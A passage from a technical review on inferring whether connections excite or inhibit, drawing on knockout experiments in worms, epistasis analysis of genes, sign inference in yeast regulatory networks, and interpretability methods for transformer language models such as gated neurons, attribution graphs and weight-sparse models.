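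The theorem requires that all weights and biases be nonzero, that the biases within a layer differ in size, and that the ratios between certain weights not be simple fractions. Randomly chosen weights almost always meet these conditions, but when they don't, networks with different signs can give the same output. For example, if two hidden units have identical incoming weights and biases, the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. Outgoing weights of 3 and −1 then give the same output as 1 and 1, although only the first pair includes an inhibitory connection. Knocking out the first unit distinguishes the two cases, because it leaves a weight of −1 in one and 1 in the other.

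Where the conditions hold, knockouts add little in principle. They remove the ambiguity about order by showing which physical unit occupies which position in the network, but they cannot rule out any of the reversals. They are still useful in practice, because the theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the output for every possible input, which no experimenter has.

### Units with a floor at zero

Which symmetries a network has depends on its response function, as Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, note in introducing their own uniqueness results. The logistic curve has the same S shape as tanh but runs from 0 to 1, so reversing a logistic unit's incoming weights and bias turns its activation *h* into 1 − *h*. To keep the output unchanged, one must reverse the outgoing weight *w* and also add *w* to the target's bias:

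(−*w*)(1 − *h*) + *w* = *wh*.

The original and reversed versions agree on every input, and they still agree if the experimenter holds the unit at its average. They disagree if the experimenter sets the unit to zero, because the target then receives nothing from the original unit, while the reversed version still has the extra *w* in the target's bias. Setting a logistic unit to zero can therefore reveal a sign that can't be found by observing the intact network.

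Many artificial networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, whose output is max(0, *z*). Reversing all of a ReLU's weights changes what the network computes, because the unit can't produce the negative activation that would make up for the reversed outgoing weights. But there is another way to reverse it, which relies on the identity

max(0, *z*) = *z* + max(0, −*z*).

The incoming weights change sign, the outgoing weights do not, and another part of the network has to supply the missing *z*. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes this mechanism. In the networks it covers, the missing part comes from hidden units that never switch off and so respond in proportion to their input. A direct connection from input to output can also supply it.

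For example, a network might have one input *x*, a hidden unit *h* = max(0, *x*) and an output equal to *h*. A second network has *h* = max(0, −*x*) and an output equal to *h* plus *x*. Both networks output max(0, *x*) for every input, although the input excites the hidden unit in the first and inhibits it in the second. When *x* is 2, both outputs are 2. Setting the hidden unit to zero changes the output to 0 in the first network but leaves it at 2 in the second, so one knockout separates them.

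Bagherian, Gornet and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits*, removed this ambiguity without a knockout. They studied networks with one layer of ReLUs plus direct connections, a layout similar to some circuits in the retina. Their theorem states that the outputs determine the weights, apart from the order and scale of the hidden units, if all the weights into the hidden layer are positive or zero and no unit is disconnected or redundant. The condition on the weights rules out the reversed version of each unit. This condition is reasonable for the retina, where biologists know that the corresponding synapses are excitatory. But it means that the theorem assumes some of the signs to find the rest of the circuit.

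The results are more favourable for ordinary ReLU networks without such direct connections than for tanh networks. According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), unless two units switch on and off at exactly the same inputs, a network with one hidden layer has only two symmetries: reordering the units, and multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Neither operation changes whether a connection excites or inhibits.

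Deeper networks are less predictable. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved that any such network with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a region of weights that the output determines, up to order and scale. "Most" refers to network shapes, and a given network's weights may lie outside that region. They also found regions where no unit is superfluous but the weights can vary without affecting the output. One cause, which Gegenfurtner and colleagues analyse, is that a first-layer unit may switch on or off only at inputs where every second-layer unit is silent, so the switch does not affect the output.

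### One sign per neuron

If each neuron must either excite all its targets or inhibit all of them, most reversals become impossible, because reversing a hidden unit changes the signs of its incoming connections from other neurons. When a neuron excites ten targets and one of them is reversed, the neuron then excites nine and inhibits one. Its connections share one sign only if all ten targets are reversed together. If one of the targets is the measured output, which cannot be reversed, none of the others can be either.

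In the circuit of A and B, an experimenter who knows the connection strengths can identify the signs of all three connections by removing only A, provided that A's outgoing connections all have the same sign. The knockout shows that A's direct connection is excitatory and that the two connections through B have opposite signs. A must therefore also excite B, so B must be inhibitory.

The one-sign rule reduces the number of indistinguishable versions even more in bigger circuits. Without the rule, a tanh network with three hidden layers of ten units, in which every input and hidden unit connects to all the units in the next layer, has 2³⁰, or about a billion, indistinguishable versions. With the rule, each hidden layer can only flip as a whole, which leaves 2³, or eight.

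But the rule can give the wrong signs if it is false. Suppose that A inhibits B and excites the output, and that B is excitatory. If responses are proportional to input, the knockout results are the same as before. An experimenter who assumes one sign per neuron will find only one possible answer, that A excites B and B is inhibitory. Two of the three signs are then wrong, and no further knockout in this circuit would reveal the error. Some neurons do have mixed signs, such as the worm's AWC neuron.

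### Removing two units

Removing both A and B from the circuit reveals something that neither single knockout can. The table gives the output for each combination of knockouts in the original circuit, in the circuit with B reversed, and in the reversed circuit when B's activity cannot fall below zero.

| Units removed | A excites B, B inhibits output | A inhibits B, B excites output | Same as previous column, but B has a floor at zero |
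| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the original circuit, removing A raises the output from 2 to 3 when B is present but lowers it from 4 to 3 when B is absent, because A then affects the output only through its direct excitation. The strength of the indirect path is the output of the intact circuit plus the output without both units, minus the two single-knockout outputs, which is 2 + 3 − 3 − 4 = −2. This is the product of the strengths of the two connections through B. An experimenter could therefore work out from these four outputs alone that the direct effect is +1 and the indirect effect is −2.

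The second column is identical to the first, as the symmetry requires. B's activity is −2 in the reversed circuit, so removing B raises its activity to zero. In the last column, A can't push B's activity below zero, so the intact output changes from 2 to 4 and the measurements rule out this circuit.

Rectified units also make it possible to tell double excitation from double inhibition. In both cases the path from A to the output is excitatory overall, so removing A lowers the output. Suppose in one circuit that B = max(0, A) and the output is 3 + B. In another, B has a bias of 1 and A inhibits it, so B = max(0, 1 − A), and the output is 4 − B. If A's activity is 1, the results are:

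| Units removed | Double excitation | Double inhibition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 |
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| A and B | 3 | 4 |

Removing B has no effect in the doubly inhibitory circuit, because A was already keeping B silent. That result alone could also mean that B has no path to the output. Once A is gone, B becomes active, and removing B as well raises the output from 3 to 4, which shows that B is inhibitory. Since the path as a whole is excitatory, A must inhibit B. So a double knockout may identify the sign of a unit that looks irrelevant after a single knockout.

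### Epistasis

Geneticists have applied this reasoning to genes for decades and call it *epistasis analysis*. If an organism that lacks two genes looks like one that lacks only the first, the loss of the first gene masks the loss of the second.

Two genes that control sex in *C. elegans* illustrate the method. Worms with two X chromosomes normally become hermaphrodites, and worms with one become males. Without the gene *her-1*, worms with one X become hermaphrodites. Without *tra-1*, worms with two X become males. Worms that lack both genes are male, so losing *tra-1* masks the loss of *her-1*. The simplest explanation is that *her-1* acts by repressing *tra-1*, so losing *her-1* has no effect when *tra-1* is already missing.

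Avery and Wasserman set out general rules for such inferences in 1992. *Quantitative Epistasis Analysis and Pathway Inference from Genetic Interaction Data* (Phenix, Morin and colleagues, 2011) restates them for a pathway that responds to a signal, where each deletion has an effect only when the signal is on or only when it is off. If the two deletions have effects in opposite signal states, the masked gene acts earlier and represses the other. If they have effects in the same state, the masked gene acts later and the other gene activates it.

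If we treat A's activity as the signal, the rules give the right answer for the circuit of A and B. Removing either unit changes the output when A is active but not when A is silent. Once A is gone, removing B makes no difference (the output is 3 either way), so B is the masked unit. B must therefore come after A, and A must excite it. The rules would give the same answer for the circuit with B reversed, but there it would be wrong. Under these rules, a gene is either on or off, so it cannot have the negative activity that the reversed circuit needs.

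Phenix and colleagues show that the rules also depend on the wiring. The rule for opposite states works only if the earlier gene acts entirely through the later one. The rule for the same state works only if the earlier gene has a second route to the trait. Many genes also have functions unrelated to the signal, so deleting them has an effect whether the signal is on or off, and neither rule applies. To cancel out these unrelated effects, the team measures all four combinations of deletions with the signal on and with it off, and analyses the difference.

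The method combined measurements of growth and gene activity to recover almost 80% of the known relationships between pairs of genes that yeast uses to digest galactose, with no false positives. That is a good result for a well-studied pathway with a clear order and a signal that the experimenter can switch on and off.

Crawling worms provide no such signal, and their results also depend on what is measured. In the lesion data of Rakowski and colleagues, losing PVC appears to mask the effect of killing AVA on the forward fraction, but not on the length of forward runs. Killing AVA lowered the fraction from 0.76 to 0.57 in worms with PVC, but in worms without PVC the fraction was 0.86 whether or not AVA was alive. A geneticist might infer from these fractions that AVA inhibits PVC. Yet among worms without PVC, killing AVA still cut the average forward run from 12.0 seconds to 4.09.

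### Signs from gene knockouts

With thousands of genes, researchers need to combine many knockouts. Yeang, Ideker and Jaakkola (2003), in *Physical network models*, started from a map of which yeast proteins bind to each other and which genes they bind to. Like a connectome, the map shows contacts without signs. For each deletion, they looked for a path from the deleted gene to each gene whose activity changed. The signs along the path had to multiply to +1 if that gene's activity fell and to −1 if it rose.

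Their analysis of 46 genes involved in yeast mating produced four equally good solutions, which differed only in their signs. One ambiguous path ran from STE12 through MCM1 to other genes. The data determined the product of the two signs but not the individual signs, as with the two connections through B. Deleting MCM1 might have determined them, but yeast cannot live without it.

When the team withheld some knockout effects, the models still predicted them from the rest with an error rate between 2.8% and 5.9%. But some of the inferred signs contradicted established biology. For example, the model labeled the connection from FUS3 to STE12 inhibitory, although FUS3 is known to activate STE12. Correct predictions of new knockouts are therefore weaker evidence for individual signs than they may seem, because assignments with different signs can make the same predictions.

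*Validation and refinement of gene-regulatory pathways on a network of physical interactions* (Yeang, Mak and colleagues, 2005) applied the method across the yeast genome, using 273 deletion experiments. Of the 965 interactions that lay on explanatory paths, the data determined the signs of 194 and left 771 ambiguous. Earlier small-scale experiments had established the signs of 50 of the 194, and the inferred signs matched in 48 cases.

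One ambiguous case was a path from SWI4 through SOK2 to MSN4. Deleting SWI4 had raised the activity of MSN4's target genes, which could mean that SWI4 activates SOK2 and SOK2 represses MSN4, or that SWI4 represses SOK2 and SOK2 activates MSN4. The team then deleted SOK2 and MSN4 in separate strains. The target genes became more active without SOK2 and less active without MSN4. So MSN4 activates the target genes, SOK2 represses MSN4, and SWI4 activates SOK2. Single knockouts were enough here because the team could delete each intermediate gene, and deleting a gene can only reduce its activity.

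More recently, *Signing protein–protein interaction networks* extended the approach to a human network built from 545,673 measured interactions. It infers signs from experiments that suppress genes one at a time in a leukaemia cell line.

### Choosing the next knockout

Yeang and colleagues did not pick their new deletions by intuition alone. For each possible experiment, they estimated how much the result would reduce their uncertainty about the signs:

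information gain = *H*(*M*) − *H*(*M* | *Y*).

*H*(*M*) measures the uncertainty about which sign assignment *M* is correct, and *H*(*M* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the result *Y*. An experiment provides no information if all the remaining assignments predict the same result. If eight assignments are equally likely, an experiment that splits them into two groups of four provides one bit of information, while one that separates a single assignment from the other seven provides only 0.54 bits on average.

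The circuit of A and B shows why the obvious next experiment may not be the best. Suppose that responses are proportional to input and the experimenter knows the connection strengths, but can see only whether the output rises or falls. Removing A raises the output, which leaves four of the eight sign assignments. The obvious next experiment is to remove B alone, but that would raise the output under all four assignments and so rule out none of them. Removing A from a circuit that already lacks B lowers the output if A's direct connection is excitatory and raises it if that connection is inhibitory, so either result leaves two of the four assignments. Those two differ by a reversal of B, and no zero knockout can separate them.

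In simulations of the yeast network, choosing deletions by information gain resolved half of the ambiguous interactions after ten experiments, while choosing the genes with the most connections took more than 25. Progress slowed after about 40 experiments, when 70% of the interactions had been resolved, because most of the others were isolated and each needed its own knockout. The first four simulated deletions resolved about 280 interactions, but the four real deletions resolved 60. The simulation assumed that every interaction on the map was real and picked the best deletion each time, while the real deletions all targeted one pathway.

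Yeang and colleagues acknowledge that single deletions miss genes that can stand in for each other, and suggest deleting genes in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. In *Flow-based network analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, Bacik, Schaub and colleagues (2016) simulated all 38,781 double ablations among 279 worm neurons to find pairs whose joint removal was unusually disruptive. A search like this can narrow down which pairs to ablate in real worms. But their model treats signals as a fluid spreading through the wiring, with no inhibition, so it finds pairs that matter for the flow. To find pairs that would settle signs, one would have to simulate each double ablation under the competing sign assignments and check where the predictions differ.

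### Exact ties and practical ones

When two sign assignments fit equally well, it helps to know whether the tie is exact, because more data cannot break an exact tie, such as the one between a tanh network and its reversed version. In a practical tie, the two assignments make different predictions, but the difference is too small for the available measurements to detect.

Weak connections are a common cause. Suppose a unit with an activity of 1 has one connection, of strength *w*, directly to the output. Removing the unit changes the output by −*w* if the connection is excitatory and by +*w* if it is inhibitory, so the predictions differ by 2*w*. If a single measurement has a standard deviation of σ, separating the predictions by four standard errors takes

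*n* = (4σ / 2*w*)²

measurements. With σ = 0.5, a connection of strength 1 needs one measurement and a connection of strength 0.05 needs 400. AVB's near-tie in the worm fits is of this practical kind.

Unknown strengths also create ambiguity. If an experimenter knows only that removing A raises the output by 1, the direct and indirect effects of A could be +1 and −2, −0.5 and −0.5, or any other pair that adds up to −1. Repeating the single knockout of A can never distinguish these pairs, but the double knockout can. Calling effects "unidentifiable" therefore always requires saying which experiments are allowed.

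In their simulations, Bagherian and colleagues found that a circuit could be hard to recover even when their theorem suggested that its weights were unique. With known signs and about 500 adjustable weights, their fitting procedure recovered most of the circuit. With more adjustable weights, it did much worse on circuits with direct connections. They suspect that the procedure got stuck on poor solutions. They also note that the theorem requires negative inputs, which the simulated circuits never received, so different weights may sometimes have produced exactly the same responses.

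The choice of input mattered when data were scarce. In one circuit, the team needed about 400 random checkerboard images to reach a given accuracy, compared with about 630 natural photographs. Better inputs can thus reduce the amount of data needed, but only for practical ties.

The usual error bars on fitted weights can fail to reveal an exact tie between sign patterns. They measure how much the fit worsens when the weights change slightly, but a reversed network usually differs in the signs of several large weights. The error bars can therefore be very narrow even when the fitted signs are wrong. A more reliable check is to reverse each unit, refit the other quantities, and see whether the score changes.

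### Recording or stimulating the hidden units

Measuring a hidden unit directly breaks the sign-flip symmetry, because the unit's activity has opposite signs in the two versions. In the circuit of A and B, removing A lowers B's activity from 2 to 0 in the original version and raises it from −2 to 0 in the reversed one. If B's activity falls, then A excites B, and B must inhibit the output because the product of the two signs is known to be negative.

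Stimulation works similarly. If an experimenter shines light known to excite B, the output falls in the original circuit and rises in the reversed one. The light acts as an extra incoming connection whose sign is known, so the two circuits would respond alike only if that sign were reversed too.

One informative measurement per hidden unit is enough to choose among all 2ⁿ versions of a network with *n* hidden units. The measurement doesn't have to isolate a direct connection, because even if stimulating one neuron changes another through several paths, the reversed version predicts a change in the opposite direction. If the one-sign rule holds in the layered network described earlier, one recording per layer would be enough. These measurements determine only the reversals and do not separate direct from indirect effects.

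This works only if the recording has a meaningful direction. Voltage and calcium signals have one, because a neuron that becomes more active releases more transmitter. A researcher can also read the sign of each activation in an artificial tanh network, but a copy of the network with the opposite hidden activations would do the same job. A hidden connection that is inhibitory in one copy could therefore be excitatory in another.

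## Reading signs from the weights of an artificial network

Researchers can read the signs of an artificial network's weights directly, so they don't have to search through sign assignments as Rakowski and colleagues did for the worm. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, remark that neuroscientists might very much want the connection signs and strengths that AI researchers already have. Researchers still have to work out what each sign means for the network's behaviour, which is easy for a simple unit but much harder in a transformer, the design behind most current language models.

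### From a weight to an effect

A ReLU unit with activation *h* adds *wh* to the input of a target, where *w* is the weight between them. Because *h* is never negative, the unit can directly raise the target's input only if *w* is positive, and lower it only if *w* is negative. If *h* is 3 and *w* is −0.5, setting the unit to zero raises the target's input by 1.5. The target's output may still not change. If the target is also a ReLU and its total input rises from −4 to −2.5, its output stays at zero.

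In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) brought this way of reading weights into current interpretability research. They studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and described positive weights as exciting the later neuron and negative weights as inhibiting it. One of their examples is a neuron that detects curves at a particular angle. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects it to a simpler curve detector, with one weight for each nearby position in the image, and the strong positive weights lie along the curve. The team later set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original, which is good evidence that they had understood what the weights do.

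Each number in that grid combines weights from two successive steps, and Olah and colleagues note that multiplying them together ignores a ReLU in between. Voss and colleagues describe a case where this kind of shortcut hides the signs. Some neurons in InceptionV1 detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. They receive excitation from two sets of earlier neurons, one for each arrangement. At a given position, fine texture excites one set and inhibits the other. If those weights are +1 and −1, and both sets excite the boundary detector with weight 1, the combined weight is

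(+1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = 0.

But an extra unit of fine texture raises the boundary detector's input by 1 when only the first set is active and lowers it by 1 when only the second set is active. The combined weight is zero because these opposite effects cancel. Voss and colleagues suggest calculating the effect for a particular image instead, which gives a sign that holds for that image.

### One sign for each token

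A transformer keeps a list of numbers, the *residual stream*, for each token in the text. Its layers add to this list one after another. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which contain the neurons, process each token's list separately. At the end, the *unembedding* matrix turns the list into logits.

To find a neuron's direct effect on a token, researchers multiply the neuron's output weights by the token's row of the unembedding matrix. Leaving aside a normalization step,

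direct effect on the logit of token *t* = *h* × (*u*ₜ · *w*_out),

where *h* is the neuron's activation, *w*_out is its list of output weights and *u*ₜ is the token's row. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, use this projection to see which tokens a neuron promotes or suppresses. A typical neuron promotes some tokens and suppresses others, so it has no unit sign, only a separate sign for each token.

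Even the sign of a neuron's effect on one token's logit can mislead, because the token's probability also depends on the other logits. Suppose "cat", "dog" and "fish" are the only possible tokens and have equal logits, and a neuron adds 1 to "cat", 3 to "dog" and nothing to "fish". The probability of "cat" falls from 33% to 11% even though its logit rises, because the "dog" logit rises more. It is safer to say that the neuron raises "cat" relative to "fish" and "dog" relative to "cat".

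### A gated unit with two correct signs

Many recent language models, including Llama, OLMo and Gemma, use *gated* neurons, which multiply two quantities together. One set of weights gives the gate input *g*, and another set, the up-projection, gives the up input *u*. In Llama and OLMo, the activation is

*h* = Swish(*g*) × *u*, with Swish(*z*) = *z* / (1 + exp[−*z*]).

Swish is close to *z* when *z* is large and close to zero when *z* is very negative. In between, it dips to about −0.28. Since *u* can have either sign, a gated neuron, unlike a ReLU neuron, can have a strongly negative activation.

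Suppose a neuron's output weights add 0.5 to the logit of "review" for each unit of activation. The table gives its direct effect for four combinations of inputs.

| Gate input | Up input | Activation | Change in the "review" logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | +2.64 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | −2.64 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 | −0.40 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 | +0.40 |

If we negate all the up-projection and output weights, an up input of 3 becomes −3, and each unit of activation subtracts 0.5 from the logit. In the first row, the activation becomes −5.28 and its effect is −0.5 × −5.28 = +2.64, as before. The effects in the other rows are also unchanged. The output weight for "review" is positive in one version of the neuron and negative in the other, but we can't distinguish the versions with any input or standard ablation. This is the same kind of sign-flip symmetry as in a tanh network. It doesn't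 extend to the gate weights, because Swish(−2) is −0.24, while Swish(2) is 1.76.

We therefore can't infer anything from the sign of a gated neuron's output weight until we combine it with the up-projection. Even then, the sign of the effect depends on the gate input. In the example, raising the up input by 1 raises the logit by 0.88 when the gate input is 2, but lowers it by 0.13 when the gate input is −1.

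Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron in OLMo-7B that promotes the token "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses that token if its activation is positive. Its largest negative activations occur where the context suggests a time but the model is not yet predicting "when". Whether this neuron excites or inhibits "when" therefore depends on the context.

### Comparing a neuron's input with its output

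Gerstner and Schütze avoid the arbitrary choice of sign by comparing a neuron's output weights with its input weights. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of weights that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated lists and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity between the up-projection and output weights does not change when both are negated. The similarity between the gate and output weights does change sign, so they ignore its sign and use only its size. With a cutoff of 0.5, this gives six classes:

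| Output compared with up-projection | Output aligned with gate | Output not aligned with gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same direction | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite direction | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Little similarity | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron adds more of the direction it detects, and a depletion neuron removes some of it. A conditional neuron of either type does so only when a separate signal opens its gate. For example, a conditional enrichment neuron might strengthen a prediction of "review" only if the model also predicts a verb.

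The classification needs only the weights, so Gerstner and Schütze applied it to every MLP neuron in 12 models. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of the neurons belonged to the five classes other than orthogonal output, and more than 80% of those were conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the median similarity between up-projection and output weights was positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the last layers. Neurons in the early and middle layers therefore tend to add to the directions they detect, while those in the last layers tend to remove them.

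But an enrichment neuron is not necessarily excitatory. If the residual stream contains a direction that makes "review" less likely, a conditional enrichment neuron can strengthen that direction and so suppress the word. The class describes how a neuron's output relates to its input, so the neuron's effect on a particular token also depends on that input.

A weakly negative gate input can also reverse the behaviour that the weights suggest. One depletion neuron in OLMo-7B usually removes the direction for "again". But on the token "once", where "again" was a plausible continuation, the gate input was weakly negative and the neuron strengthened "again" instead. These reversals are limited in size because Swish never falls far below zero.

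Gerstner and Schütze's case studies cover only six neurons, all from the last few layers and all chosen as likely to be easy to interpret. They had not yet ablated neurons to test whether the classes play the roles they proposed. Their results may also apply only to gated models, since earlier research on GPT-2, which has no gates, found what they call depletion neurons mostly in the earlier layers.

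### Attention heads

The contents that an attention head moves also pass through two sets of weights. The *value* matrix *V* extracts information from each earlier token, and the *output* matrix *O* writes the result into the residual stream. If the head gives token *j* an attention weight of α*ⱼ*, its output is

Σⱼ α*ⱼ* *O* *V* *x*ⱼ,

where *x*ⱼ is the normalized residual stream at token *j*. Only the product *OV* affects the result. In a head with a single channel, a value weight of 2 and an output weight of −3 do exactly the same as −2 and 3. With more channels, one can mix the channels in any reversible way after *V* and undo the mixing before *O*. In an ordinary transformer, the sign of a single value weight or output weight therefore has no fixed meaning.

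To interpret the product of *V* and *O*, we can multiply a direction that represents "Paris" in the residual stream by both matrices and project the result onto the logits. If the value for "Paris" is positive, attending to an earlier "Paris" directly promotes that word. Attention weights are never negative, so they can shrink this effect but can't reverse it.

Attention weights can still change the overall result, because a head's weights usually add up to one. If a change in the text makes the head attend more to "Paris", it must attend less to other tokens, which weakens their promoting or suppressing effects. The *query* and *key* matrices determine the attention weights, and again only their product matters. A component can therefore influence a logit by changing what a head moves or where it attends, and the two effects may have opposite signs.

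### Normalization and later layers

The model rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it. A common method, RMSNorm, divides every number in the stream by the root mean square of all the numbers, so the size of each contribution after rescaling depends on all the others.

Suppose the stream has two channels, with values 3 and 0, and a token's logit equals the first channel after normalization. The root mean square is 2.12, so the logit is 3/2.12 = 1.41. A neuron then adds 0.5 to the first channel and 4 to the second. Its weight for the token is positive, but the root mean square rises to 3.76 and the logit falls to 3.5/3.76 = 0.93.

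Researchers often hold the divisor fixed to simplify these calculations. With the divisor fixed at 3.76, the neuron appears to add 0.5/3.76, or 0.13, to the logit, but it actually lowers the logit by 0.48. Real models have thousands of channels, so one neuron rarely changes the divisor this much, though many components together can have a large effect. In several families of language models, the residual stream grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) relays a suggestion that this growth lets new information outweigh old information without any layer having to subtract the old.

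Later layers can respond to what an earlier neuron adds. If an early neuron promotes the token "again" and a depletion neuron in the last layer then removes what that neuron added, the direct effect is positive but the total effect may be close to zero or negative. Projecting output weights onto tokens gives only the direct effect, so it is more informative for neurons near the end of a model, where few layers remain to change the result.

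### Signed edges in attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed a way to follow signs through many layers at once. They first trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a set of up to 30 million features that approximates the outputs of a model's MLP layers. Only a few features are active on any token, and many have a recognizable meaning. Substituting these features for the MLP layers gives a *replacement model*.

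For a particular prompt, they then make a local version of the replacement model. It keeps the attention weights and normalization divisors from the original model's run and adds the transcoder's errors back in as constants. With these quantities frozen, each active feature contributes a fixed amount to the input of every later feature. The result is an *attribution graph*, in which the edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is

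edge = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ.

Here *a*ₛ is the activation of *s*, and *w*ₛₜ is its weight onto *t*, summed over all paths that do not pass through another feature. Some paths run straight along the residual stream, and others through the value and output matrices of attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Since activations are never negative, an edge has the same sign as *w*ₛₜ.

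On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%. Its graph has a path from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to features related to basketball. The basketball features have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit, so the same features excite one output and inhibit another.

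The sign of an edge may change from one prompt to another, even though the model's weights stay the same. Suppose *s* acts on *t* with a weight of −0.2 along the residual stream and, through an attention head, with a weight of +1 multiplied by the head's attention to *s*. If that attention is 0.1, the total is −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, and the edge is inhibitory. If it is 0.6, the total is +0.4, and the edge is excitatory.

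Freezing attention also leaves out any effect a feature has on where a head attends. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes "Sally" as the next word, but it has no edge showing that the model found this name because it followed "Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents a method that finds the signals responsible for a head's attention from a single run, without a replacement model.

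The graph may also give the wrong sign because the replacement model works differently from the original. Without the error corrections, Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement model for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The local version always reproduces the original's outputs because of the added constants, so the match is not evidence that its edges are correct.

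In a more direct check, the team ablated features in the original model and measured how much other features changed. The graphs predicted the relative sizes of these changes fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But the predicted and measured changes were both unsigned, so an edge that was excitatory in the graph and inhibitory in the model could still have counted as a success. The next section covers interventions that keep the sign, which are a better test.

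### Inhibition that leaves no trace

Attribution graphs normally include only active features. If one feature inhibits another so strongly that the second stays inactive, the graph omits both the second feature and the negative edge leading to it. The worm's calcium recordings had a similar limitation.

Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or says it can't. Features for familiar people suppress the model's "can't answer" features. In a prompt about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features don't appear in the graph, even though their inactivity helps explain why the model answers. The team found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and including features that were active in either case.

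One might hope to avoid the problem by reading the weights between features directly. For paths along the residual stream, these weights are the same on every prompt. But with millions of features sharing one stream, almost every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this *interference*. To find the weights that matter, they multiply each weight *V*ₛₜ by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together:

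score = *V*ₛₜ × average(*a*ₛ*a*ₜ) / average(*a*ₜ).

This works reasonably well for excitatory connections and badly for inhibitory ones. If *s* always silences *t*, the product *a*ₛ*a*ₜ is always zero, so the score is zero however strong the weight is. The filter therefore removes the most effective inhibitory connections along with the irrelevant ones. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, they found many large negative weights between features that were never active together, but counts of joint activity cannot distinguish the weights that prevented activity from those that never mattered.

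### Training models with fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero during training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. With so few connections, a researcher can follow the signs in the model itself, without needing a replacement.

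One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The first MLP layer writes to two channels of the residual stream. One is positive for either kind of opening quote, and the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote. A later attention head uses the first channel to find the opening quote and copies the second channel's value to the end of the text, where that value promotes the matching mark. The circuit has nine connections, and Gao and colleagues show the sign of each.

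The copied value can be positive or negative, so the same head promotes a double quote in one text and a single quote in another. Its weights have fixed signs, but whether the head is excitatory or inhibitory again depends on the output and the input.

The sign-flip symmetry also applies to the residual stream's channels, so the second channel could just as well be negative for double quotes and positive for single quotes. RMSNorm does not prevent this, because its scaling factor depends only on the squares of the values. To give zero a special meaning, Gao and colleagues chose RMSNorm over an alternative that subtracts the average of all the channels, but this choice does not give a channel a natural positive direction. In another of their models, a strongly negative value marks lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon.

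Gao and colleagues read one of these circuits and correctly predicted an error the model would make. In this model, an attention head estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did ordinary dense models of similar ability. The prediction depended on the size of the signal as well as the signs of the weights, but its success is strong evidence that the team understood how the circuit works.

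Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable models. Other circuits were harder to isolate than the quotation-mark circuit, whose components have 41 connections in all, including the nine that the task uses. The components of the bracket-counting circuit have 283. Connections that a task does not use may matter on other texts, where the same component could have a different effect.

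In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined how often a single weight has a describable role across all kinds of text. They set one MLP weight to zero at a time, found the positions in the text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule for recognizing such positions. To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. This had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all positions and keep working on new text.

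By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models had a reliable description. The figure was 9.6% for a second sparse model, trained on simple stories, and 1.5% for a dense model of the same design. It was 0.4% for Pythia-70m, a small dense language model trained on varied text. Sparse training helps, but even in the sparse models most weights have no reliable description. Some of those weights have almost no effect on predictions, and others may have a role too complicated for a short rule.

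These descriptions identify when a weight matters, but not whether it raises or lowers a particular output. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured how much the predictions changed, but not in which direction. To find the direction, a researcher would have to combine a weight's description with the sign of the weight, the sign of the activation it multiplies, and the effect of the target neuron on the chosen token.

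## Ablation and activation patching as tests of sign

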